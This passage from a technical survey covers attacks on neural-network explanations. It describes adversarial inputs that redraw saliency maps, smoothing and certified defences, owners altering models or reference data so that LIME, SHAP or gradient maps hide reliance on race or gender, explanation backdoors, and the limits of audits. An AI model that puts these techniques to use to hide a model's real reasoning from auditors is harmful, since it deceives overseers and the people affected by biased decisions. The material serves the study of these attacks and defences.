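$$\lVert\phi(x')-\phi_{\text{target}}\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $f$ here stands for the network's whole output vector. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps the output constant. Minimising the first term requires the gradient of a gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. The researchers therefore replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation while searching, then tested the finished image on the original network. Ghorbani and colleagues had used the same trick.

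For each of six explanation methods, they altered 100 ImageNet photographs to make each one's explanation map match a target map from another photograph. The methods were gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution, which adds learned patterns to the backward pass. In every case, the new map closely resembled the target, the photograph looked almost the same and the predicted class did not change. The median change in the output was around 0.001. In one example, the target was instead a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

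These attacks took up to a few thousand steps and needed full access to the network. They show what is possible under those conditions, but they don't measure how often maps mislead people without an attack.

### Curvature and smoothing

For a small change $\delta$ in the input, the gradient changes by approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The second derivatives of a linear model are zero, so an attack cannot change its gradient. In a model with a single non-linearity, $f(x)=g(w\cdot x)$, the gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so an attack can only make the whole map brighter or dimmer, although Ghorbani and colleagues call this the simplest vulnerable model. An attack can change which pixels stand out only if the model has at least two non-parallel weight vectors, as in the maximum example.

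Dombrowski and colleagues turned the idea into a bound. All the inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If a short step along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be strongly curved there. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient rescaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby inputs with the same score. Then

$$\lVert n(p)-n(p_0)\rVert\ \le\ |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\ \le\ \beta\,C\,d(p,p_0).$$

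Here $d$ is the distance along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's greatest curvature nearby, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The bound assumes that the gradient does not shrink to zero and that the network uses softplus functions instead of ReLUs:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more closely softplus follows the sharp corner of a ReLU. A ReLU has infinite curvature at the corner, so the bound gives it no protection. Lowering $\beta$ rounds the corner and tightens the bound.

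In the maximum example, $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. Replacing the ReLU with a softplus gives $x_1$ the weight

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x_1-x_2)}}$$

and $x_2$ the rest. With $\beta=1$, the weight on $x_1$ is 0.5025 at the first point and 0.4975 at the second, so the explanation barely changes. The greatest curvature is about $0.71\beta$, and the points are 0.014 apart, so the bound allows the rescaled gradient to change by at most 0.01, which is about how much it does change. The corresponding change for the original function is 1.41. With $\beta=1000$, the bound is 10, which is useless because two vectors of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart.

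SmoothGrad has a similar effect. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a single ReLU neuron, softplus smoothing gives the average gradient under a particular kind of near-Gaussian noise. In the maximum example, SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 gives $x_1$ a weight of about 0.503 and then 0.497. For deeper networks, the only evidence of equivalence is that the maps look alike. Softplus smoothing takes less compute because it needs one pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

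Applying either kind of smoothing to manipulated images restored the original maps. This tested smoothing against an attacker who does not expect it. An attacker who expects it can target the smoothed map directly, and that attack was still possible, though much less effective.

### Image-text models and one-step attacks

More recent attacks target newer networks or need less access to the model. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. CLIP compares a vector for the whole image with a vector for each candidate description. Comparing a description with each patch of the image gives a heatmap of how well each patch matches it. Their attack, X-Shift, makes selected patches match a different description, such as "ground", while a second term in the attack's objective preserves the original label,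 such as "bench".

They measured success by the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, which is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. Across three sizes of CLIP, the overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. An overlap of 0.5 between sets of equal size means two thirds of the patches stayed the same. The attack therefore replaced roughly a third of the top patches on ImageNet and few on Flickr30k, which is far short of producing an arbitrary map.

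Babadi and Karimipour report that no probability changed by more than 0.004 on average and treat this as evidence of a stable prediction. This evidence is weak because, in their own comparison, ordinary attacks that did change the label moved no probability by more than 0.0061. Their test of the attack's components is also puzzling. Removing the term that targets the explanation lowered the overlap from 0.79 to 0.72, so the map changed more without it, although they describe that version as having little effect. The maps do change, but it is unclear whether the attack works for the stated reason.

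The attack from Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, needs only the network's predictions and explanations, and a supply of other images. It has three stages:

1. Find the class that the network considers second most likely for the image, and choose another image that it assigns to that class with high confidence.
2. Compute the explanation of the second image and select the features that contribute most to its class.
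3. Blend those features faintly into the same positions in the original image.

The following results compare the attack with Gaussian noise at the same settings for DeepLIFT SHAP, which approximates Shapley values using many reference inputs. The change in the explanation is the sum of absolute differences as a percentage of the original map's total, so it can exceed 100%.

| Network | Blending weight | Share of features | Change in explanation: attack | Change in explanation: noise |
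|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16 | 3% | 1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| ViT-B16 | 6% | 10% | 109.3% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 3% | 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 6% | 10% | 52.8% | 49.9% |

On ViT-B16, a vision transformer, the attack changed the explanation about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, it changed the explanation barely more than noise did, and sometimes less. The attack also had an advantage in this comparison because it altered the images more than the noise did. At the stronger setting, the attack changed ViT-B16's confidence by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for noise. The effect of noise alone on the explanations may be the more important result, since noise requires no attacker.

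### Stability from ordinary training

Smoothing changes the explanation method, and adversarial training slows learning. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that ordinary training with a higher learning rate (larger update steps) can make gradient maps more stable with almost no extra computation.

In the researchers' explanation, large steps overshoot where the loss curves sharply, so training settles in flatter regions. According to earlier theory, a measure of total curvature with respect to the parameters cannot exceed about $2/\eta$ for a learning rate $\eta$. Other results connect this curvature to how strongly the network responds to its inputs. Combining these results requires an assumption about how signals in the layers grow with the learning rate. The researchers checked this assumption only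 on a small network for handwritten digits.

They define a map's sensitivity as the largest distance an attack can create between the original map and the new one, after rescaling both to length 1. A value of 0 means no change, and 1.41 means the maps are perpendicular. They also subtract a penalty for changing the network's output, but its weight is only 0.0001, so some attacks may have altered the prediction too.

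| Network trained on ImageNette | Explanation | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Plain gradient | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Vision transformer | Plain gradient | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Vision transformer | Attention, last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Vision transformer | Attention rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Vision transformer | Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 |

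ResNet-50's accuracy also rose, from 77% to 83%. Penalising the gradient directly gave 84% accuracy and a sensitivity of 0.11, but training took about four times as long. Adversarial training gave 78% accuracy and a sensitivity of 0.21.

The last three rows concern attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different patches of an image. Each layer assigns weights that determine how much one patch draws on the others, and some explanations display these weights as a map. Attention rollout and attention flow trace the weights back through all the layers. A higher learning rate made both methods much less stable.

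The researchers attribute this to softmax, the step that makes each patch's weights positive and forces them to add up to 1. An attacker can shift the weights only slightly if they must stay close to uniform, but much further if they can concentrate on a few patches. Higher learning rates produce more concentrated weights. The proof concerns only the largest possible change, so a map with concentrated weights may still be stable in practice.

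The transformer trained with a low learning rate produced stable maps largely because they were almost uniform, which also made them nearly useless as explanations. The average entropy of its attention weights was 5.26, and the maximum was 5.27.

The benefit often fails to carry over, but not always. On CIFAR-10, the higher learning rate lowered the sensitivity of last-layer attention from 0.91 to zero but raised that of rollout from 0.70 to 0.77. Replacing softmax with a function that does not force the weights to sum to 1 restored the benefit for rollout on ImageNette, where sensitivity fell from 0.29 to 0.17. But the sensitivity of a method that combines attention with gradients rose from 0.73 to 1.01.

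### Whether the model or the explanation changed

In the maximum example, the gradient is right at both points. At (1.01, 1.00), a tiny increase in $x_1$ raises the output and a tiny increase in $x_2$ does nothing. At (1.00, 1.01), the reverse is true. A faithful gradient therefore has to flip between the two points, so the flip does not show that gradient explanations are broken. Ghorbani and colleagues accept this in their discussion, where they write that the saliency map is "doing what it is supposed to do" and attribute the fragility to the network.

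This defence works if the question is how the network responds to tiny changes, but people usually want to know something broader, such as which parts of the input the prediction depends on. At (1.01, 1.00), gradient times input attributes the whole output of 1.01 to $x_1$. Yet setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by only 0.01, because $x_2$ is almost as large. The attribution was already misleading about what would happen if a feature were missing, and the attack only exposed the problem. Shapley values split the credit almost equally at both points because they take removals into account.

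The same reasoning applies to the photographs. If an invisible change makes a gradient map spell out a sentence, the network's slopes at that image do form those letters. But the label and scores stay the same, so slopes at a single point evidently reveal little about why the network chose the label. The defence also does not extend to guided backpropagation, which discards part of the signal and so does not measure the network's slope.

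### What a smoothed map describes

If the original gradient is correct, a smoothed one describes something other than the original function. In the maximum example, the softplus version with $\beta=1$ outputs about 1.70 at both points instead of 1.01. Its gradient at (1.01, 1.00) implies that a tiny increase in $x_2$ raises the output by about half as much, but that increase has no effect on the original function's output.

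In a deep network, the differences between softplus and ReLU can build up from layer to layer. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50 with softplus functions, using $\beta=1$, which Dombrowski and colleagues had found to work well. The sensitivity of the gradient maps fell to zero, but accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes, so the stable maps described a network that could no longer classify images. When they trained the network with softplus from the start, accuracy was 75% and sensitivity was 0.10, and the maps described the network that made the predictions.

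SmoothGrad keeps the original network, but its map describes the average score over noisy copies of the image, not the score of the image itself. This is useful if the noise resembles variation that people care about, such as camera sensor noise. The map also depends on the amount of noise, so anyone reading a smoothed map needs to know the noise level or the value of $\beta$.

### Redefining similar inputs

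Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, also argue that attacks on explanations confuse weaknesses of the method with weaknesses of the network. Two images that look alike to a person may not be alike to the network, and then their explanations should differ. They propose comparing explanations only for inputs that are similar in both respects:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\rho\quad\text{and}\quad|f(x')-f(x)|\le\delta$$

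where $f$ is the score of the predicted class. A method's robustness is the average distance between its attributions for $x$ and for such inputs. To generate the inputs, the researchers train a small image generator on about 1,500 copies of a single image, with an added term that controls the score.

Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained and badly trained networks on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. The badly trained networks were trained for only one or two passes over the data, and their accuracy on digits was 69%, compared with 99% for the well-trained ones. An existing measure of sensitivity ranked the explanation methods differently for the two kinds of network. The new measure gave the same ranking for both, which they take as evidence that it measures the method and not the network. But the ranking could also be consistent because the definition does not rescale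 the attributions, so a method that produces larger numbers will tend to look less robust on any network.

The proposal does not resolve the maximum example. The two inputs are 0.014 apart and have identical outputs, so they count as similar however small $\delta$ is, and the definition still penalises the gradient for a correct answer. A network can reach the same output in different ways. Requiring both inputs to activate the same ReLUs would exclude the example, but such inputs always have the same gradient, so plain gradients would always pass the test. The researchers also deliberately chose a large $\delta$ in their experiments, which made the condition on outputs loose. Their illustrations allow the score to differ by up to 5.

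Their results for SmoothGrad support the concern about smoothing. It was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, measured by how well the attributions predicted the effect of removing random groups of features. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less robust but had higher fidelity. These fidelity scores are uncertain because removing half the pixels of an image produces off-manifold inputs, but they are evidence against choosing an explanation method by its stability alone.

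### Combining several methods

Another possible defence is to average the maps from several methods, in the hope that an attack on one won't affect the others. If an attack changes only one of five maps, the average moves only a fifth as much as that map. In the maximum example, averaging integrated gradients with Shapley values gives (0.76, 0.25) at the first point and (0.25, 0.76) at the second. The change is about half as large as for integrated gradients alone, but the two features still swap rank.

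Averaging helps most when methods fail on different inputs, but Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the sensitivities of different methods were highly correlated, both for gradient-based maps and for attention-based ones. They attacked each method separately, so this does not prove that one altered image would fool them all. Babadi and Karimipour show pictures in which an image altered to change CLIP's own heatmap also changes the maps of three other methods. However, they give no measurements, and they describe those methods as unreliable on CLIP even without an attack.

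An attacker who knows which methods are in the average can also target them together by adding their losses. Averaging therefore makes the attack harder by an unknown amount, with no guarantee of robustness. The average is also harder to interpret. Integrated gradients divides up a difference between two scores, while a plain gradient is a rate of change, so averaging them gives a number that has neither meaning.

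### Certified explanations

A certificate proves that no change within a stated distance can alter some property of the explanation. Earlier certificates usually covered a whole image with one number, such as the minimum overlap between the top pixels before and after an attack. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. Their procedure works with any attribution method:

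1. Add Gaussian noise to the image and compute the attribution map.
2. Mark the top $K$% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Repeat this for 100 noisy copies.
4. Certify a pixel if it almost always receives the same mark, and otherwise leave it undecided.

More precisely, the probability of that mark under the noise must exceed a threshold $\tau$. The mark then cannot change for any alteration with $\ell_2$ norm below

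$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

With noise of $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, the radius is 0.10. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

The researchers tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. In maps computed at the level of input pixels, plain gradients, gradient times input, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE did best. RISE hides random parts of an image many times and averages the masks, weighted by the resulting scores, so it has some smoothing built in. These two methods were also the most faithful, meaning that removing the pixels certified as important lowered the network's confidence fastest.

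A radius of 0.10 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every number in a 224 by 224 colour image by one brightness level has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.52, about 15 times the certified radius. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed changes of 8 levels, which have a norm of about 12 when applied everywhere. More noise gives a larger radius but fewer certified pixels. The certificates therefore do not rule out the attacks that first raised the problem.

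They also apply to a map that a user would not normally see, in which marks for the top $K$% of pixels replace the original importance values. A certified pixel stays in the top $K$% of the smoothed map, but its exact importance and the network's prediction may change.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue that existing certificates depend on heavily smoothed classifiers and tend to be too conservative. They offer a weaker, probabilistic guarantee called soft stability for any attribution method. They found that mild smoothing balances accuracy and stability better than heavy smoothing. A probabilistic guarantee is less useful against an attacker, because an attacker looks for the rare exceptions.

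A map can have a high certification rate and still be uninformative. Anani and colleagues also computed maps at the last spatial layer of each network and enlarged them to image size. In ResNet-18, plain gradients and guided backpropagation then had some of the highest certification rates, because they produced nearly the same grid-like pattern every time. The researchers next placed four images of different classes in a square and checked whether the certified pixels fell on the image whose class the map was supposed to explain. For these two methods, the certified pixels fell on the correct image about as often as expected by chance.

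## Models altered to give misleading explanations

A model's owner can alter the model so that its explanations mislead people about every prediction, whereas an attacker who alters inputs has to mislead people one input at a time. For example, a bank might use a model that favours men but whose explanations mention only income and debt. Researchers call this fairwashing when it hides a model's reliance on a sensitive feature, such as gender or race. Owners have a motive for it, since people in a user study that Baniecki and Biecek describe trusted a model less when its explanation included race or gender.

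If $f$ is the original model and $\tilde f$ the altered one, with attributions $\phi$ and $\tilde\phi$, the owner wants

$$\tilde f(x)\approx f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad\tilde\phi(x)\ \text{far from}\ \phi(x)\qquad\text{for every realistic input }x.$$

A model can be altered to give misleading explanations because its decisions depend only on how it behaves on realistic inputs, while most explanation methods also depend on how it behaves on unrealistic inputs.

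### Freedom off the data manifold

Take again two features that are equal in every real case, so that all the data lie on the line $x_1=x_2$. Consider the model

$$f(x)=x_1+c\,(x_1-x_2).$$

On the line the bracket is zero, so the model's predictions don't depend on $c$, but its gradient $(1+c,\,-c)$ does. The gradient attributes everything to $x_1$ when $c=0$ and everything to $x_2$ when $c=-1$. When $c=99$, it is $(100,\,-99)$. If $x_1$ is a sensitive feature, the choice of $c$ determines whether the explanation attributes anything to it.

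Other methods give the same result. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all equal $(1+c,\,-c)$ at the point (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The Shapley values come from the model's scores at (1, 0) and (0, 1), two inputs that never occur. LIME would also give these weights without its complexity penalty.

The data determine only the slope along the line. If both features rise by a small amount $h$, the score rises by $h$ whatever the value of $c$, because $(1+c)+(-c)=1$.

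Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a general version. Suppose the data lie on a smooth manifold with $d$ dimensions in an input space with $D$. For any classifier with bounded derivatives and any target map, another classifier exists that gives identical outputs on the manifold and has a gradient close to the target. With all values rescaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5,

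$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\tilde\phi_i(x)-\phi_{\text{target},i}(x)\big)^2\le\frac{d}{D}.$$

The error comes only from the $d$ directions along the manifold, where the data determine the slope; the match is exact in the others. The bound is weak for the line, where $d/D$ is ½. For CIFAR-10 photographs, Srinivas and colleagues used 128 on-manifold directions out of 3,072, which would give a bound of about 0.04.

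The theorem guarantees that such a classifier exists, but not that training can find it. Anders and colleagues therefore tested networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They altered each network so that its explanation of any image resembled the number 42. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the new explanations scored about 0.8 against the target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered network produced misleading explanations with plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation was also vulnerable.

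Their loan example shows a limit on this freedom. A bank's model computes 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank then adds the applicant's tax as a feature. Tax is always 40% of income, so 0.4 × income − tax is zero for everyone, and adding 1,000 times this quantity to the model changes no decision. For a man with an income of 1 in the model's units, gradient times input is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for tax. Gender looks negligible by comparison, although its attribution hasn't changed. Adding the attributions for income and tax gives 0.1, which was income's attribution in the original model. An analyst can undo this alteration by grouping features that always move together, but that is much harder for photographs, where the dependent features are complicated combinations of pixels.

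### A classifier that decides on race alone

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the same freedom in models for tabular data. LIME adds noise to a person's record and SHAP replaces some of its values, so the altered record can describe an impossible person, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Slack and colleagues plotted LIME's altered records alongside real ones, and the two groups were easy to tell apart.

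Their models apply a discriminatory rule to inputs that resemble real records and a harmless rule to the rest. The discriminatory rule uses only race or only gender, and the harmless rule uses a single feature unrelated to that attribute. LIME and SHAP mostly measure the harmless rule. The table shows the results on cases held back from training.

| Data | Sensitive feature | Harmless feature replaced it in first place: LIME | The same: SHAP | Agreement with the discriminatory rule (models aimed at SHAP) |
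|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 6,172 defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime: 1,994 US communities | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit: 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

Before the alteration, the model's predictions depended only on the sensitive feature, and both methods ranked it first. Afterwards, LIME ranked it second or third about as often as it did any irrelevant feature. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, while its weight for the harmless feature went from 0 to 0.42.

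SHAP was harder to mislead when the harmless rule combined two features. Race then dropped from first place in SHAP's ranking of features for only 67% of COMPAS defendants and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP's attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. When no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP divides it among several features, including race.

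The models built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the discriminatory rule, but those built to fool SHAP did not. On Communities and Crime, their decisions differed from that rule's in a quarter of cases. If the harmless feature took each of its two values half the time, the harmless rule would disagree with the discriminatory one in half of all cases, so the models must have used the harmless rule about half the time to differ in a quarter. SHAP's explanation that the harmless feature mattered would then be partly correct.

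The discrimination in these experiments is also easy to find without explanations. The COMPAS rule labels every African-American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk, so counting decisions by race would expose it. The experiments show that a model can discriminate even when its explanation looks harmless, but not that an owner could hide discrimination this extreme from an auditor who looks at outcomes.

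The attacks worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed the size of LIME's neighbourhood or the number of reference points for SHAP. Using both methods helped against models designed to mislead LIME, which failed to mislead SHAP, but models designed to mislead SHAP also misled LIME to varying degrees.

### Fine-tuning, backdoors and reference data

Owners can also mislead people in other ways:

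- **Fine-tuning:** Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained ImageNet classifiers so that their saliency maps highlighted irrelevant regions, at a cost of about two percentage points of accuracy. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) applies similar fine-tuning to explanations of a network's internal features.
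- **Backdoors:** A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, such as a small sticker in a photograph. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, built networks in which a trigger changes the explanation, or changes the prediction while the explanation stays normal or points to something harmless.
- **Poisoned reference data:** Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, left the model unchanged and selected the people with whom SHAP compares each case. This reduced the attribution of a sensitive feature by up to 90%.

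### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor who sees only the explanations a company supplies has no evidence that they describe the model in use. Baniecki and Biecek report research on a remote service that explains its decisions with a different, fair-looking model. In experiments, customers would have needed an impractically large number of queries to notice the substitution.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that an auditor can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair by querying the model. Their proof sketch describes a model that acts fairly on the inputs the auditor queries and unfairly on the real cases it decides. The argument works against LIME and SHAP, which query the model on artificial inputs. It does not cover an auditor who queries the model on a random sample of real cases, because that auditor would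 see the unfair decisions.

The auditor needs to get test cases from a source independent of the company. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) points out that fairness measures depend on the sample used, so a company can choose a sample that makes its model look fair. The paper also cites research on companies that change their decisions during an audit, so records of past decisions are better evidence than new answers from the model.

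Even with an honest sample, a difference in outcomes does not show that the model uses the sensitive feature. Laberge and colleagues give the example of decisions based on physical strength, which correlates with gender. In their scenario, an auditor finds that a model favours one group, and the company replies that acceptable features account for the gap. The auditor then uses SHAP to divide the gap in average score among the features. If the sensitive feature has a large share, the company may not deploy the model.

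The company provides the sample for this calculation, so it can cheat. Suppose a lender's model gives 20 extra points to unmarried men. Comparing an unmarried woman with an unmarried man gives gender an attribution of −20. Comparing her with a married man gives gender −10 and marital status +10. A sample with too many married men therefore understates the role of gender. If the model gave every man the same bonus, gender's attribution would be the same whichever man she was compared with, so choosing among the men would not change it.

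The auditor in this scenario already has the model's predictions for everyone, and can test statistically whether the predictions in the sample look like a random selection. The company therefore has to balance a smaller attribution against the risk of detection. In an example with income data, gender moved from the most negative attribution to sixth place, and the tests did not detect the manipulation. An auditor can prevent this manipulation by drawing the sample.

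An auditor with access to the training data can also see which features vary together and train a comparison model. A difference between the two models' explanations would not prove tampering, since unaltered models trained on the same data can also have different explanations.

An experiment by Heo and colleagues suggests that a regulator could detect their alteration without the original model or the training data, although they argue otherwise. They altered a network so that its Grad-CAM maps avoided the most important pixels, then removed pixels from images in different orders. Removing the pixels that the original map ranked highest affected the original and altered networks about equally, so both still relied on the same parts of the image. Removing the pixels that the false map ranked highest had less effect than removing random ones. A regulator could make this last comparison using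 queries alone. However, images with missing pixels are off-manifold, so an owner who expected the test could prepare for it.

The weights let the auditor calculate gradients exactly and check that the audited model is the one in use, but they are not enough on their own to show that an explanation is misleading. In the line example, the auditor can read the model's real weights, $(1+c,\,-c)$, but also needs to know that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. The altered loan model has weights of 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which would alert an analyst who knew how the two are related. In deep networks, there is no such obvious sign. When Heo and colleagues added random noise to the weights, the altered network lost accuracy in much the same way as the original.

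Popoola and Sheppard recommend inspecting weights directly or using models that people can interpret without a separate explanation method. But the line example shows that even a linear model, which is usually considered easy to interpret, can be misleading. The auditor needs both the weights and the true distribution of inputs.

### Sampling on the manifold

The most direct way to counter the attack by Slack and colleagues is to calculate explanations only from realistic inputs. Baniecki and Biecek describe several versions of this defense. One draws SHAP's replacement values from data near the case being explained, and another generates artificial values that preserve the correlations between features. A third lets the user restrict the inputs that LIME may create. A fourth detects unusual inputs and discards them before calculating the explanation. In experiments, these methods revealed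 much of what was hidden in the altered models.

In the line example, Shapley values calculated from realistic inputs are again (½, ½) at the point (1, 1), whatever the value of $c$, so the owner can no longer change the explanation. But a model that uses only $x_1$ also gets the same explanation as one that uses only $x_2$. If $x_1$ is gender and $x_2$ is a perfect substitute for it, a bank whose model ignores gender gets the same explanation as a bank whose model uses only gender.

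Whether this is a fault depends on the question being asked. The two banks treat every real applicant identically, so there is no difference in their decisions to find, but a law that forbids the explicit use of gender would still apply to them differently. In practice, one feature is rarely a perfect substitute for another. The few applicants for whom the two features differ are the most informative, but they are also the ones a sampling method has the least data about.

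These methods need a good description of the real data. If the company supplies that data, the auditor is again exposed to selective sampling.

### Projected gradients and smoothing

Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of an explanation that points off the manifold. In the line example, projecting $(1+c,\,-c)$ onto the line also gives (½, ½) for every $c$. In their image experiments, the projected maps of the original and altered networks looked alike. When they then altered networks specifically to change the projected maps, the attack was much less effective than on ordinary maps.

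The method requires estimating the manifold's directions at each image. For digits and clothing, the researchers fitted a flat surface through similar training images. For CIFAR-10, they needed an autoencoder and about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe ImageNet as computationally demanding and unsolved.

Small errors in the estimated direction of the line can also matter. With $c=99$, the part of the gradient along the line has length 0.71 and the part off it has length 141. An error of one degree leaves about 2.5 of the off-line part, which is more than three times the correct value of 0.71.

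SmoothGrad also resisted alteration to some extent. Heo and colleagues could produce a convincingly false SmoothGrad map only with a loss of about 10 percentage points in top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses. But smoothing offers no general protection. In the line example, the gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging it over noisy inputs changes nothing.

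Grad-CAM passes the randomisation tests that Adebayo and colleagues proposed, yet fine-tuning changed its maps easily.

### SHLIME and other combinations

Slack and colleagues found that LIME worked well until a model became good at recognising artificial inputs, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail earlier, but gradually. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried to combine these strengths by multiplying the two attributions for each feature. They first reproduced the COMPAS results, then varied how well the altered model recognised artificial inputs, measured by F1 score (1 is perfect detection).

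The combined method's accuracy stayed above 80% up to an F1 score of about 0.75 and then declined gradually. LIME alone also performed well until roughly that point, so the main benefit of the combined method is a slower decline afterwards.

Chauhan and colleagues did not build a model to mislead the combined method, so it is unknown how well the method resists an owner who prepares for it. They also did not test whether it explains models that have not been altered as well as LIME or SHAP does. Because the combined method multiplies the LIME and SHAP values, misleading one of the two methods can be enough. If LIME gives race a weight of zero, as in the COMPAS example, the product is zero however large SHAP's value is. The researchers also treat SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but they can be negative, and two negative attributions give a positive product.

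Comparing methods without merging them avoids these problems. Heo and colleagues altered a ResNet50 so that relevance propagation highlighted the edges of each image. This also made plain gradients misleading on 81% of images and Grad-CAM on 42%. When they altered the network to make Grad-CAM misleading instead, the other two methods were misleading on less than 1% of images. Disagreement between methods can therefore be a warning that a model has been altered, but methods also disagree on unaltered models, and agreement may mean that one alteration has affected every method.

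Backdoors have received less attention. In 2023, Baniecki and Biecek listed them among the attacks that no defence clearly addressed. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence that uses batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations with averages fixed during training. Random testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the explanations look normal until the trigger appears.

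### Which explanations have proved fragile

Pachl, Langer and colleagues point out in *A View on Vulnerabilites* that most attacks on explanations require detailed knowledge of the model and the explanation method. This requirement limits outsiders but not the model's owners. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) similarly notes that attacks like the one on LIME and SHAP often need the training data or the ability to retrain the model.

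Pachl and colleagues found few published attacks on counterfactual explanations, on explanations based on human concepts, or on models for text, graphs and time series. Untested methods may be as fragile as the popular ones. Defences have had even less scrutiny. Baniecki and Biecek found no research on attacks designed to get around them, apart from tests by the defences' own inventors.

In the table, "moved" means that researchers substantially changed the explanation while mostly preserving the predictions. "Untested" means that the works discussed above report no such attack.

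| Explanation family | Altered inputs | Altered models or reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients and gradient times input | Moved, even to a chosen picture | Moved by fine-tuning; gradients also by backdoors |
| Integrated gradients | Moved, but harder to attack than plain gradients | Moved by Anders and colleagues |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Moved, even to a chosen picture | Moved by fine-tuning and backdoors |
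| Grad-CAM and similar activation maps | Moved | Moved by fine-tuning and backdoors |
| SmoothGrad | Partly resisted; attacks aimed at it were weaker | Partly resisted; Heo and colleagues lost much accuracy |
| LIME | Moved for text and images | Moved in 91% to 100% of cases by Slack and colleagues |
| SHAP, treating features as independent | Moved on a vision transformer; little more than noise on ResNet-18 | Moved in 67% to 100% of cases; also by selective reference data |
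| LIME or SHAP limited to realistic inputs | Untested | Resisted attacks aimed at the ordinary versions |
| Projected gradients | Untested | Mostly resisted, even when Anders and colleagues aimed at them |
| SHLIME | Untested | Partly resisted attacks aimed at LIME or SHAP; untested against its own |
| Attention maps | Moved to varying degrees, depending on training | Untested |
| Counterfactual explanations | Little tested | Moved by fine-tuning, in one attack that Baniecki and Biecek list |
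| Concept-based explanations | Untested | Moved by poisoned data |
| Abductive and contrastive explanations | Untested | Untested |

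## Explaining where a prediction's uncertainty comes from

A feature can strongly affect how uncertain a prediction is without affecting the prediction itself. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The outcome follows a normal distribution with mean $x_1$ and standard deviation $x_2$. The best prediction is $x_1$, so an ordinary attribution assigns $x_2$ zero importance, even though $x_2$ alone determines how large the prediction's error is likely to be.

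The same thing happens with real data. In *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) explain a model that forecasts bicycle rentals. Whether it was a working day strongly affected the predicted number of rentals but had little effect on the uncertainty of the day's forecast. The reverse was true of the temperature and humidity at 6 a.m.

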